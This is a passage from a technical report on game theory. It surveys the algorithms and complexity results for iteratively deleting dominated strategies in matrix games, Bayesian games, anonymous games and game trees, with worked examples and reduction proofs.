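Deleting weakly dominated strategies until none remain takes polynomial time, as with strict dominance. To find mixed dominators, the analyst changes the linear program to maximise the mixture's total gain over the tested strategy across all columns, while requiring the mixture to do at least as well in each one. If the total is above 0, the strategy is weakly dominated. For pure dominators, the counting method of Knuth and colleagues needs a second count for each pair of strategies, the number of columns where the potential dominator does strictly better. The analyst deletes the other strategy when the pair's blocking count is zero and this second count is positive.

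It is much harder to find out what other orders could have achieved. Conitzer and Sandholm studied two such questions:

- Does some order of deletion remove a given strategy?
- Does some order leave exactly one strategy for each player?

Both problems are NP-complete, even for two players and payoffs of only 0 and 1. They are in NP because a suitable order of removal can be checked step by step in polynomial time.

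With these payoffs, any strategy that a mixture weakly dominates is also weakly dominated by a pure strategy. Suppose a mixture weakly dominates *d*. Wherever *d* gives 1, every pure strategy in the mixture must also give 1, or the average would fall below 1. At least one of them must give 1 somewhere that *d* gives 0, so it weakly dominates *d* by itself.

### Turning a formula into a game

The proof starts from satisfiability, a standard NP-complete problem. The task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x or not y", is true. Conitzer and Sandholm turn the formula into a game in which the order of deletion determines whether each variable is true or false.

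Each variable *v* gets four rows and a column *t_v*. All the variables share one more column, *t*₁. The row player's payoffs are:

| | *t_v* | *t*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0 | 1 |
| **T′** | 1 | 0 |
| **F** | 1 | 0 |
| **F′** | 0 | 1 |

Deleting T′ represents making *v* true, and deleting F′ represents making it false. The rest of the game ensures that only T can dominate T′ and only F can dominate F′. The columns *t_v* and *t*₁ give the column player a payoff of 0 in every row, so the analyst can delete them at any time.

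Column *t_v* blocks the deletion of T′, and *t*₁ is the only column that backs it, so the analyst can delete T′ only after deleting *t_v* and while *t*₁ remains. For F′ the two columns swap roles, so the analyst can delete F′ only after deleting *t*₁ and while *t_v* remains. No order allows both deletions, so no variable can be both true and false.

Each clause has a column, plus one variant of that column for each variable in the clause. For the clause "x or not y", the clause's column gives the column player a higher payoff than the variant for x only in the T′ row of x. The variant gives a higher payoff in another row, which the analyst can leave in place. Once the analyst deletes the T′ row of x, the variant weakly dominates the clause's column. The same holds for the "not y" variant and the F′ row of y. So the analyst can delete a clause's column exactly when the choices made so far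 make the clause true.

The strategy in question is a row Z, which only one other row, Y, can ever dominate. Z gives a higher payoff than Y against every clause's column and a lower one against one further column. The analyst can therefore delete Z only after deleting the columns of all the clauses.

Take the formula made up of "x or y" and "not x or not y". One order that deletes Z runs as follows:

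1. Delete *t_x*, then the T′ row of x, which makes x true.
2. Delete *t*₁, then the F′ row of y, which makes y false. The column *t_y* is still there to back this deletion.
3. Delete the column of the first clause using its variant for x, and the column of the second using its variant for "not y".
4. Delete Z.

Deleting *t*₁ first removes the only backing for both T′ rows. Neither variable can then become true, so the column for "x or y" stays, and so does Z. If no choice of values satisfies a formula, Z remains under every order of deletion. A fast method for deciding whether some order deletes Z would therefore also decide whether the formula can be satisfied.

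The construction needs some strategies that survive every order of deletion. To protect a row, the proof adds a duplicate of it and a new column against which only these two rows have payoff 1. No other row can then dominate either of them, and duplicates do not weakly dominate each other. The new column also survives, because it is the column player's only best reply to the duplicate.

For the second question, Conitzer and Sandholm add three strategies for each player. While Z is in the game, these six strategies neither dominate anything nor are dominated. Once Z is gone, they make possible a series of deletions that ends in a single cell. In *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies*, Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1993) had already proved a weaker version of this result. Their proof needed the nine payoffs from 0 to 8 and covered only dominance by pure strategies.

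Finding the order of removal that leaves the smallest game is at least as hard as deciding whether any order leaves a single cell, because solving the first problem also solves the second.

### Ties that matter to only one player

Weak dominance differs from strict dominance only when a player gets the same payoff from two strategies against the same opposing play. Without such ties, the order of removal does not affect the result. Ties practically never occur when payoffs are random real numbers, but they are common in games with few possible payoffs, such as win or lose, and in matrices derived from game trees.

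Many payoff ties do not make the result depend on the order of deletion. *Order independence for iterated weak dominance* (Marx and Swinkels, 1997) defines a narrower relation called nice weak dominance. Strategy *s* nicely weakly dominates *d* if it weakly dominates *d* and, wherever the two give their own player equal payoffs, they also give every other player equal payoffs. Under this relation, the order of deletion does not affect the final game, provided that the analyst merges duplicate strategies at the end and ignores strategy names.

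Apt gives a short proof of why this works. Suppose *s* nicely weakly dominates *d*, and the analyst then deletes every column in which *s* gives the row player a higher payoff than *d*. The two rows now give the row player equal payoffs in all remaining columns, so by the definition of nice weak dominance they also give the column player equal payoffs. Row *d* is now a full duplicate of *s*, and the analyst can still remove it by merging the two. Since a deletion can turn nice weak dominance into duplication but always leaves *d* removable in one of these ways, a version of Newman's Lemma completes the proof.

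In the game with the payoff of 3, U and D give the row player the same payoff against L, but the column player gets 3 from U and 1 from D. Neither row nicely dominates the other, so nice elimination deletes only M and R and keeps both rows. Marx and Swinkels proved that nice elimination gives an upper bound on what any order of ordinary weak elimination leaves. Here one order leaves U against L and the other leaves D against L, and the result of nice elimination contains both.

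In some games, whenever a player's choice between two strategies doesn't affect their own payoff, given what the others play, it doesn't affect anyone else's either. Weak and nice weak dominance then coincide, so ordinary weak elimination is also independent of order, up to duplicate strategies and strategy names. An earlier working paper, *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance* (1993), reports that the matrix of any generic game tree, one whose payoffs contain no coincidences, has this property. Two plans in such a tree tie when they lead to the same endpoint, so each player gets the same payoff from either plan. Player 2's two plans after T in the threat game are an example.

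According to Apt, it is enough for the condition to hold for pairs of strategies in which one weakly dominates the other at some stage. The original two-by-three game meets this looser requirement. Different orders of deletion can leave different strategies, but after duplicates are merged, every order leaves a single cell in which both players get 1.

### Deleting everything at once

Another way to obtain a single result is to delete all weakly dominated strategies of both players in each round. This is safe because two strategies cannot weakly dominate each other, as they can under very weak dominance. Every deleted strategy therefore has a dominator that survives the round.

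Deleting everything at once may leave more strategies than a well-chosen order, or fewer than a badly chosen one. In the two-by-three game, the first round removes M and R and leaves both rows, although two other orders reach a single cell. Apt's paper contains a game in which it does better:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B** | 2, 1 | 1, 0 |

T weakly dominates B, and L weakly dominates R. Deleting B and R at once leaves only the cell (T, L). If the analyst deletes only B, then L and R tie, so both stay.

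Østerdal (2003), in *Iterated weak dominance and subgame dominance*, proved that in games where every tie is shared, the strategies left after *k* rounds of deleting some of the weakly dominated strategies can be reduced further to a set equivalent to what *k* rounds of deleting all of them would leave. In Apt's game, this further reduction merges L and R.

### Two players with opposed interests

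In a constant-sum game the payoffs of the two players always add up to the same number. Subtracting a constant makes such a game zero-sum, so the difference is only one of presentation. Every tie for one player is a tie for the other, so all orders of weak elimination lead to the same payoffs. The surviving strategies can still differ, as in this game from Brandt and colleagues, where the entries show whether the row player wins (1) or loses (0):

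| | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 1 |
| **b** | 0 | 1 |
| **c** | 1 | 0 |

Row a weakly dominates both b and c. If the analyst deletes b first, *y* weakly dominates *x*, because *y* wins for the column player against c and *x* never wins. If the analyst deletes c first, *x* weakly dominates *y*, because *x* wins against b and *y* never wins. The row player wins in every possible final cell.

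Brandt and colleagues proved that in constant-sum games it can be decided in polynomial time whether some order of removal deletes a given strategy. Their algorithm covers dominance by pure strategies. It lists every pair of a possible dominator and an opposing strategy against which the dominator does strictly better than the tested strategy. For each pair, it deletes strategies outside the pair, in any order, until no more can be deleted. If the tested strategy is deleted in one of these runs, the answer is yes. For column *x* above, the only pair is *y* and c. Keeping both, the algorithm deletes b and then *x*. In a game with 100 strategies on each side, there are at most 9,900 pairs to try.

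The algorithm is correct because in a constant-sum game an unplanned deletion can delay the deletions in a plan but cannot prevent them, as long as the protected pair stays. Suppose a plan required deleting row *r*, but the column that backed this deletion has already gone. Row *r* has to stay for now, which matters only if it later blocks a deletion that the plan needs, say that of column *j* because of column *k*. Let *s* be the row that dominated *r* in the plan or, if the plan has deleted that row too by this point, the row that replaced it. With *u* for the row player's payoff,

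*u*(*r*, *j*) < *u*(*r*, *k*) ≤ *u*(*s*, *k*) ≤ *u*(*s*, *j*).

The first inequality holds because *r* blocks the deletion of *j*, which means that against *r* the column player does better with *j* than with *k*, so the row player does worse. The second holds because *s* is at least as good as *r*. The third holds because *s* does not block the deletion of *j*. So *s* gives a higher payoff than *r* against *j*, and column *j* backs the deletion of *r*. The analyst deletes *r* and then deletes *j* as planned.

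However, it is NP-complete to decide whether some order leads to a given smaller game, even when every outcome is a win for one player and a loss for the other. Brandt and colleagues found this surprising, because they knew of no other natural problem about constant-sum matrices that was so hard. Their proof also encodes a formula. Each variable has one column for "true" and one for "false", and the analyst has to delete one of the two while a special column *a* is still present to back the deletion of another row. Column *a* also blocks the deletion of each clause's row, so the analyst can delete that row only after deleting *a*, and only with the column of some true literal as backing. The analyst has to delete all these rows to reach the specified game.

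The problem is hard only because strategies with identical payoffs count as different. To find out which payoffs can remain, the analyst can delete weakly dominated strategies in any order.

### Ranking games

With more than two players, "opposed interests" can mean several things. Brandt, Fischer and Shoham (2006) study ranking games in *On Strictly Competitive Multi-Player Games*. In these games, each outcome ranks the players, and each player cares only about their own place. Examples include games with a single winner and games with a single loser, such as musical chairs.

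A ranking game with two players is a win-or-lose game. Brandt, Fischer and Shoham showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some order of deletions reduces such a game to one cell. If the row player wins in that cell, the surviving row must win against every column in the original game. If any columns beat that row, the last of them to be deleted could only have been dominated by another column that also beats the row, and none was left.

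With three or more players, the same question is NP-complete, whatever value the players place on the middle ranks. The proof starts from Conitzer and Sandholm's games with payoffs 0 and 1. It replaces each strategy with two copies and each cell with a two-by-two block of rankings that include a third player. If both original players got 0 in a cell, for example, the third player comes first throughout the block, and the other two alternate between second and third. This alternation cancels any advantage that one of them would gain from a ranking without ties. Some order of elimination deletes both copies of a strategy exactly when some order deletes the original. Finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum game also becomes hard when a third player is added.

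The two-player case also becomes hard if a win-or-lose game allows an outcome in which both players lose. Brandt and colleagues proved that it is then NP-complete to decide whether some order deletes a given strategy, and also whether some order leaves a single cell. They left the single-cell question open for constant-sum games with more than two possible payoffs.

### How the difficulty depends on the payoffs

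Pauly collected the results on whether some order of removal deletes a given strategy, and filled most of the gaps. The table below covers dominance by pure strategies and uses this report's names for the kinds of dominance. "Sequential" means P-complete, and "parallel" means that many processors can answer the question quickly.

| Game | Strict | Weak | Very weak | Weak, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
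| Any, three or more payoffs | sequential | NP-complete | NP-complete | sequential |
| Any, two payoffs | parallel | NP-complete | at least sequential, otherwise open | sequential |
| Constant-sum, four or more payoffs | sequential | sequential | sequential | sequential |
| Constant-sum, three payoffs | parallel | sequential | sequential | sequential |
| Constant-sum, two payoffs | parallel | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

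Nobody had shown whether the three polynomial cases in the last row are sequential or parallel. Pauly restated them as puzzles about deleting points from a graph, hoping this would make them easier to settle.

Very weak dominance is NP-complete for a different reason from weak dominance. In Pauly's proof, each variable has two rows that pay the row player the same, so the analyst may delete either of them at any time. The two rows pay the column player differently, so the choice of which to delete determines which columns the analyst can delete later, regardless of when the choice is made. The difficulty disappears in constant-sum games, where rows that tie for one player tie for both. In these games, Pauly's algorithm deletes strategies in any order, except that the strategy under test may never be used to eliminate another.

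Pauly concludes that it is unrealistic to assume that people eliminate weakly dominated strategies in complicated situations, because deciding whether to disregard a strategy could take too much computation. This objection applies to someone who considers every possible order of elimination, but deleting all weakly dominated strategies in each round gives a definite answer in polynomial time.

### Choosing an order when one equilibrium is enough

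An analyst who needs only one equilibrium can delete weakly dominated strategies in any order, because the proof that deletion is safe works for every order. Searching for the best order makes little sense, since finding it is NP-hard. Once no weakly dominated strategies remain, continuing with very weak dominance is more useful, because it removes ties like those among the 100 rows.

The order of deletion affects which equilibrium the solver finds. In the game where U against L gives the column player 3, L is the column player's only reasonable choice, and any mixture of U and D is an equilibrium strategy for the row player. The column player's equilibrium payoff can therefore be anything from 1 to 3. Deleting M first leaves only the equilibrium where the column player gets 3, and deleting R first leaves only the one where the column player gets 1. Stopping after strict elimination preserves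 the whole range, because strict elimination loses no equilibria, and in this game it leaves just two cells.

The surviving equilibrium may also have weaknesses that don't show in the smaller game. An equilibrium is perfect if it still makes sense when players occasionally choose a strategy by mistake, and proper if it also allows for players making more harmful mistakes much less often. *Hybrid Procedures* (Koriyama and Núñez, 2013) shows that an outcome can be perfect or proper in the reduced game but not in the original, because the deleted strategies no longer count as possible mistakes. Even when every order of deletion leads to the same single cell, that outcome need not be a proper equilibrium of the full game. An analyst who needs a perfect or proper equilibrium therefore has to check it against the original matrix.

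## Games with private types

A game with a short description can have a matrix too large to write down, often because players have private information. In a sealed-bid auction, for example, each bidder knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the others. Game theorists model such situations as Bayesian games, in which chance gives each player a type, such as a valuation, and each player sees only their own type before choosing an action. In the version that Conitzer and Sandholm study, types are independent, and a player's payoff depends on their own type and everyone's actions.

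A pure strategy in a Bayesian game specifies an action for every type. A bidder with five possible valuations and three possible bids has 3^5 = 243 pure strategies, and each further valuation triples the number. The matrix grows exponentially with the number of types, as it does with the size of a game tree, so applying the methods of the last two sections to the matrix would take exponential time. To be practical, the methods have to work on the short description of the game.

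### Deleting one action for one type

Suppose the winner of the auction pays their own bid, and the highest of the three bids is above the lowest valuation. A bidder with that valuation can lose money by bidding high but can never make any, while a bid below the valuation never loses money. The analyst can therefore delete the high bid for this type. That one comparison removes every strategy that bids high at the lowest valuation, whatever it bids at the other four, which is 3^4 = 81 of the 243 strategies. If the analyst can delete one bid for each of the five valuations, only 2^5 = 32 strategies remain.

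How much this helps depends on the solver. A solver that works on the matrix now has 32 rows instead of 243. In a two-player zero-sum game, the sequence form needs only one variable for each combination of type and action, so the same deletions reduce the bidder's variables from 15 to 10.

Testing type by type misses some dominated strategies. In this example, the row player has two equally likely types, and each can play *a* or *b*:

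| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **Type 1, *a*** | 0 | 0 |
| **Type 1, *b*** | 3 | −1 |
| **Type 2, *a*** | 0 | 0 |
| **Type 2, *b*** | −1 | 3 |

Neither type has a dominated action, because each does better with *b* against one column and with *a* against the other. But always playing *b* gives an average payoff of 1 against either column, while always playing *a* gives 0, so the strategy "always *a*" is strictly dominated. Game Theory 101's *Ex Ante and Interim Dominance* notes that a strategy is dominated whenever it assigns a type a dominated action, but can also be dominated without doing so.

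Testing type by type lets each type hold its own belief about the opponent. Type 1 should play *a* only if the opponent plays R at least three quarters of the time, and type 2 only if the opponent plays L that often. Each belief is reasonable by itself. But the two types are the same player before the types are drawn, and no single belief justifies *a* for both types.

Deleting "always *a*" does not shorten the description of the game, though, because the other three strategies between them still use both actions for each type. The analyst therefore cannot remove any line of the table.

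### Testing a whole strategy

Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether another pure strategy strictly or weakly dominates a given pure strategy in a Bayesian game, even if all types are equally likely. In a matrix game, answering the same question only requires comparing rows.

Their proof again encodes a logical formula. The row player has one type for each variable and three actions: "true", "false" and "pass". The column player has one action for each clause. Passing always pays 0. If a type's choice of "true" or "false" makes the clause true, it pays as much as there are variables, and otherwise it pays −1. Here are the row player's payoffs for two variables and four clauses:

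| | x or y | x or not y | not x or y | not x or not y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x: true** | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| **x: false** | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| **y: true** | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| **y: false** | −1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| **x or y: pass** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The problem is to decide whether some pure strategy dominates "always pass". Suppose the formula has only the clauses in the first and last columns. The strategy "true for x, false for y" makes both clauses true. Against each clause, one type gets 2 and the other gets −1, which averages 1/2, so this strategy dominates passing. In general, the gain of one type that makes the clause true outweighs any losses by the others. If no type makes the clause true, the average is negative unless every type passes. So a strategy dominates "always pass" exactly when its choices make every clause true.

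With all four clauses, no choice of values satisfies the formula. Every row strategy except "always pass" has a negative average payoff against some column, so no pure strategy dominates "always pass".

But a mixed strategy does dominate passing. If each type tosses a fair coin between "true" and "false", it gets 1/2 on average against every clause, and so does the player. No assignment of values can make each clause half true for each type, as the coin does. This mixture dominates passing in any game that the proof produces from clauses with at least two different variables, whether or not the formula has a solution. The proof that the question is hard for pure strategies therefore doesn't show that it is hard for mixed ones.

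A mixed strategy could in principle be a lottery over all 243 plans of the bidder. But the expected payoff is a weighted sum over types, so it depends only on how likely each type is to play each action. The bidder's lottery comes down to 15 probabilities. Conitzer and Sandholm's linear program searches for these probabilities directly. As with matrices, the analyst first adds a constant to make all payoffs positive. With *π*(*θ*) for the probability of type *θ*, *u*(*θ*, *a*, *c*) for its payoff from action *a* against the opposing action *c*, and *U*(*c*) for the expected payoff of the tested strategy against *c*, the program is:

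minimise the sum of *p*(*θ*, *a*) over all types and actions

subject to Σ *π*(*θ*) *u*(*θ*, *a*, *c*) *p*(*θ*, *a*) ≥ *U*(*c*) for every opposing action *c*, with the sum again over all types and actions,

and Σ *p*(*θ*, *a*) ≤ 1 for every type *θ*, with the sum over that type's actions and no *p* below 0.

By the same argument as for a matrix, the tested strategy is strictly dominated exactly when the minimum is below the number of types.

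In the game with four clauses, adding 2 to every payoff turns 2, −1 and 0 into 4, 1 and 2. The solution gives weight 0.4 to "true" and 0.4 to "false" for each type. Each type then gets 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2 against every clause, which matches the payoff from passing. The total weight across both types is 1.6, less than 2, so "always pass" is strictly dominated.

To find pure dominators, the analyst would have to require every probability to be 0 or 1. Linear programs cannot express that requirement, and adding it makes the problem hard. An analyst who only wants to shrink a game has no reason to impose it, just as there is no reason to limit the size of a mixture. The matrix program for weak dominance can be adapted to types in the same way.

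### Elimination that takes exponentially many turns

The linear program tests one strategy in one round. A player with three actions and 20 types has about 3.5 billion strategies, far too many to delete one at a time. But deleting an action for one type can remove a billion of them at once, so the number of strategies alone doesn't show that elimination is slow. Conitzer and Sandholm therefore counted turns, where a turn is any number of deletions for one player before the analyst moves on to another. They constructed a game with only three players and three actions per player in which elimination by pure strategies needs exponentially many turns.

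The players sit in a circle and have the same payoffs. Each has a main type with probability 1/2 and *n* minor types that share the other half. With *ε* and *δ* for two tiny amounts, *ε* more than twice *δ*, the main type's payoffs are:

- *a* pays 0, or −1 if both other players play *c*.
- *b* pays −*ε*, or a huge loss if another player plays *a*.
- *c* always brings a huge loss.

The payoffs of every minor type are:

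- *a* always brings a huge loss.
- *b* pays −*ε*.
- *c* pays *δ* − *ε*, with a further loss of 1/2 if the player two seats along plays *c*.

The analyst first deletes every strategy with a huge loss that the player could avoid for certain. The main type then plays *a* or *b*, and the minor types play *b* or *c*. The minor types' probabilities are roughly 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, chosen so that each set of minor types has a different total. A strategy in which the main type plays *b* is therefore fully described by *q*, the total probability with which it plays *c*, and *q* has 2^*n* possible values.

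The natural replacement for such a strategy is to play *a* with the main type and *b* with all the others. Suppose the next player plays *c* with probability *r* and the player after that with probability *s*, and neither ever plays *a*. The replacement then gains

*ε*/2 − *δq* + *s*(*q* − *r*)/2.

If *r* never exceeds *q*, the last term cannot be negative, and *ε*/2 exceeds *δq*, so the replacement is better. If the other players can still play *c* with probability above *q*, the last term can be negative and much larger in magnitude than the other two. The replacement is then worse, and Conitzer and Sandholm show that no other pure strategy dominates the original either.

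So the analyst has to delete the strategies from the highest *q* down. After deleting one player's strategy with the highest *q*, the analyst cannot delete that player's next strategy until another player has also lost the strategy with that *q*. Each turn can therefore lower the smallest deleted *q* by at most one step. With three minor types there are eight steps, so the deletion takes at least eight turns. With 20 minor types it takes more than a million turns, although 567 payoffs per player describe the whole game.

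This does not prove that the problem is hard, because an algorithm need not carry out the turns one by one. Here the end result is that the main type never plays *b*. Someone who sees the pattern can delete all these strategies in one step, just as a formula gives the sum of the first million numbers without a million additions. A polynomial-time algorithm would have to find such shortcuts in every Bayesian game. Conitzer and Sandholm suspect that this may be difficult, since Knuth and colleagues showed that even elimination in a matrix is hard to speed up by doing many steps at once.

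### What is still open

Conitzer and Sandholm left open whether iterated elimination in Bayesian games can be completed in polynomial time. Nobody seems to have settled the question for whole strategies, which specify an action for every type. One obstacle is that the surviving strategies may have no short description. A list of the remaining actions for each type is enough when the analyst deletes only actions for particular types, but it can't describe what is left after the analyst deletes only the strategy "always *a*".

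Cohen and Li (2026) show in *Cursed Rationalizability* that the iterated deletion of strictly dominated actions, type by type, can be completed with a polynomial number of linear programs in any finite Bayesian game, and that the order of deletion does not affect the result. For two players with five types and three actions each, 900 programs are always enough. The procedure comes from *Interim correlated rationalizability* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris, 2007).

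With two players, this is fast because the opponent chooses separately for each of their types. To check whether a type should always switch from one action to another, the analyst needs the opposing strategy that makes the switch least attractive. The analyst can find the worst remaining action for each opposing type separately, then average the results. With five opposing types and three actions each, this takes five small searches instead of checking 243 strategies. A linear program extends the method to mixtures.

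One of Cohen and Li's examples shows how the deletions build on each other. The state is good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise, and only player 1 observes it. Each player can enter or stay out, and staying out gives a payoff of 0. Player 1's payoff from entering is 1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state. Player 2's payoff from entering is 1 if player 1 enters. If player 1 stays out, it is −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad state.

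At first, entering is not dominated for player 2, because player 1 might always take part. But for player 1, staying out is dominated in the good state and taking part is dominated in the bad state. After these two deletions, player 2's expected payoff from entering is 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2, so the analyst deletes entering as well, which solves the game.

An analyst who simplified the game by first averaging player 2's payoffs over the two states would delete the wrong action. The payoff from entering when player 1 stays out would seem to be −2, the average of −1 and −5 with weights 3/4 and 1/4. Since player 1 takes part three quarters of the time, the expected payoff from entering would seem to be 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1/4, and the analyst would delete staying out. This is a mistake because player 1 stays out only in the bad state, where the payoff from entering is −5. Cohen and Li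 study players who make this mistake, which is one explanation for why bidders in laboratory auctions often pay too much.

Ganzfried (2025) reaches a similar result for game trees in *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*. In a two-player game with perfect recall, iteratively deleting strictly or weakly dominated actions takes polynomial time at information sets where a player makes their last move. Two-player Bayesian games meet this condition because each player moves only once.

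Ganzfried leaves games with more than two players open. In these games the worst case can no longer be found separately for each type, because each opponent has to choose an action without knowing the other opponents' types. Cohen and Li's procedure avoids this problem by also testing against opponents who act as if they knew each other's types. This keeps the test fast, but it may delete fewer actions, since an action can do well against such opponents and badly against all opponents who know only their own types.

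Deleting actions type by type can also stop long before the elimination of whole strategies does. In the three-player game with exponentially many turns, this procedure deletes only *c* for the main type and *a* for the minor types. The main type's *b* is still the better action if the other players' main types play *b* and their minor types play *c*, so testing that type alone cannot remove it.

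### Games where only the numbers count

Some games with many players also have a short description. In an anonymous game, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and on how many others choose each action. Traffic and voting are typical examples. With 100 players and three actions, the full table of payoffs would have 3^100 cells. An anonymous game needs only 15,150 numbers per player, one for each combination of the player's own action and the 5,050 ways the other 99 players can divide among the three actions.

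Following one order of deletion is easy in such a game if the number of actions is fixed. The analyst only has to compare each player's actions for every split that the other players can still produce. This is enough for strict dominance, where the order doesn't affect the result. For weak dominance, Brandt, Fischer and Holzer (2010) proved in *On Iterated Dominance, Matrix Elimination, and Matched Paths* that deciding whether some order leaves each player with a single action is NP-complete with three actions, even if only two different payoffs occur. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if all players have the same payoff function and the number of actions is fixed.

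With two actions, the problem becomes a puzzle about a matrix. Suppose four people decide whether to go to a party, and each person's payoff depends only on how many go in total, themselves included. The payoffs here are those of an example by Brandt and colleagues:

| Number who go | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **1** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| **2** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
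| **3** | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **4** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

If two others go, a person who stays at home gets the payoff in row 2, and one who goes gets the payoff in row 3. So each person compares two neighbouring rows. Staying at home weakly dominates going if the person's column falls at least once from top to bottom and never rises, and going weakly dominates if the column rises at least once and never falls.

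B's column only falls, so the analyst can delete going for B. Four people can then no longer go, so the bottom row disappears. Without it, A's column only falls as well, so A stays at home and row 3 disappears. C's column is now 2, 2, 3, so C goes and row 0 disappears. D's column is left with 1 and 0, so D stays at home and only one outcome remains. If the analyst starts with C instead, row 0 disappears first. B's column then has a 2 in every remaining row, and no later step can change that, so B keeps both actions.

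The hard part is choosing whether to delete the top or bottom row at each step. If these choices are fixed in advance, finding a suitable order of players means matching players to steps, because a column that can be deleted at two steps can also be deleted at every step in between. A computer can do this matching in polynomial time. But with *n* players there are 2^*n* ways to make the choices.

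With three actions, this regularity does not hold. An action can become dominated, stop being dominated when another player deletes an action, and later become dominated again by a different action. Brandt and colleagues' proof of NP-completeness depends on such interruptions, so it does not extend to two actions. They found neither a polynomial-time algorithm nor a hardness proof for the two-action case, which appears to be still open.

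## Game trees with open or simultaneous moves

Deleting moves directly from a game tree works best when the players can see every earlier move, as in chess, so that each information set contains a single position.

### Deleting moves from the end of the tree

Chen and Micali (2013), in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games*, discuss a small game devised by Philip Reny. It has at most four moves. The table shows the payoffs of player 1 and player 2 when a move ends the game:

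| Turn | Player | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | a: 2, 0 | b: continue |
| 2 | 2 | c: 0, 1 | d: continue |
| 3 | 1 | e: 1, 0 | f: continue |
| 4 | 2 | g: 0, 2 | h: 3, 0 |

In backward induction, the analyst starts at the last turn. Player 2 gets 2 from g and 0 from h, so the analyst deletes h. At turn 3, player 1 gets 1 from e and would now get 0 from f, so the analyst deletes f. At turn 2, player 2 gets 1 from c and would get 0 from d, and at turn 1, player 1 gets 2 from a and would get 0 from b. Only a is left, and the game ends at once. The analyst examines each branch once, so the running time grows linearly with the size of the tree.

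Backward induction is also a way of eliminating weakly dominated strategies. After merging duplicate plans, the matrix of Reny's game is:

| | c | dg | dh |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **be** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **bf** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |

Deleting the move h removes the column dh, which dg weakly dominates. Deleting f removes bf, which be weakly dominates now that dh is gone. Deleting d and then b removes dg and then be, each of which is weakly dominated by that point. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, prove that this works in every finite tree with open moves, provided that at each decision the player to move gets a different payoff at each endpoint that can still be reached.

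If two moves tie, the analyst can keep either one, because each very weakly dominates the other. The result is always a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the players' plans form an equilibrium from every position onward, including positions that play never reaches. Apt and Simon show that the different ways of breaking ties produce all such equilibria. Ties can make weak elimination in the matrix stop early. In one of their examples, it deletes only a single plan, leaving several outcomes possible.

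### Deleting whole plans in chess

Deleting whole strategies while ignoring the tree may take very few rounds. Ewerhart (2000), in *Chess-like games are dominance solvable in at most two steps*, proved that two rounds are enough for any finite two-player game with open moves, opposed interests, and three possible results, such as win, draw and loss. Each round deletes all weakly dominated strategies of both players.

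If White can force a win, one round of removal is enough. A winning strategy gives White the best result against every reply, so it weakly dominates every strategy that fails to win against some reply.

If neither player can force a win, each can force at least a draw. Take any line of play that White wins. Somewhere along it, Black must have moved from a position *u*, where White could not yet force a win, to a position *w*, where White could. The two rounds remove this line as follows:

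1. In the first round, the analyst deletes every White plan that can reach *w* but does not always win from there. The same plan with a winning continuation after *w* weakly dominates it.
2. In the second round, the Black plan that moves from *u* to *w* loses to every remaining White plan that reaches *u*. Black could have avoided losing from *u*, so the analyst deletes this plan as well.

The same argument removes every line that Black wins, so only draws remain.

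The theorem doesn't make chess easier to solve, because each round of removal involves an astronomical number of plans. Even in noughts and crosses, whose tree has fewer than a million positions, the first player's options for their first three moves give more than 10^41 plans. An analyst could avoid comparing plans one by one by working out which positions each player can force a win from, but that is what backward induction computes.

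Ewerhart (2002), in *Iterated weak dominance in strictly competitive games of perfect information*, extended the result from three outcomes to any number *n*. These games need at most *n* − 1 rounds, however long the tree is, and some variants of the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue, need that many. The bound depends on opposed interests and a finite tree. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (2023) notes that an infinite version of the centipede game takes infinitely many rounds.

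These rounds do not correspond to cutting branches off the tree. Østerdal points out that the plans left after one round may not be the full set of plans for any smaller tree. A round can delete a plan because of how it combines moves, even though each of those moves still appears in some remaining plan, as happened with "always *a*" in the Bayesian game.

Østerdal therefore proposed a stricter test that does cut branches. It uses backward induction to find the value of each position. The test cuts a branch if, for the player to move, the branch's value is worse than the current position's value and even its best endpoint is no better than the current position's value. This also solves a game with *n* outcomes in at most *n* − 1 rounds. But because the test needs the values from backward induction, it shows why few rounds are enough without offering a faster way to solve the game.

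### Comparing only the strategies that reach a position

In the threat game, r only weakly dominates l, because the two plans tie if player 1 stops the game. If player 1 plays B, r is strictly better.

Conditional dominance generalises this comparison. A strategy *s* is conditionally dominated if there is an information set that satisfies two conditions:

- *s* can reach it against some of the opponents' remaining strategies.
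- Another strategy of the same player, pure or mixed, can also reach it and has a higher payoff than *s* against every remaining combination of opposing strategies that reaches it.

At the first move of the game, conditional dominance is the same as ordinary strict dominance. Later in the tree it can delete more strategies, because the comparison excludes opposing strategies that never reach the information set.

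According to Chen and Micali, Shimoji and Watson proved in 1998 that deleting all conditionally dominated strategies in each round leaves exactly the strategies rationalizable in David Pearce's sense for game trees. Roughly, these are the plans a player could justify at every information set the player reaches, using beliefs that fit the moves so far and assuming for as long as possible that the opponents are rational.

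In Reny's game, the first round deletes player 1's strategy be, because a is better, and player 2's strategy dh, because dg is better at the last turn. If player 2 gets to move, player 1 must have given up a certain payoff of 2. Only bf could have made that worthwhile, so player 2 should expect f and prefer dg, which pays 2, to c, which pays 1. The second round deletes c and bf. This leaves player 2 with dg, whereas backward induction left c, but player 1 starts with a in both cases, so player 2 never moves.

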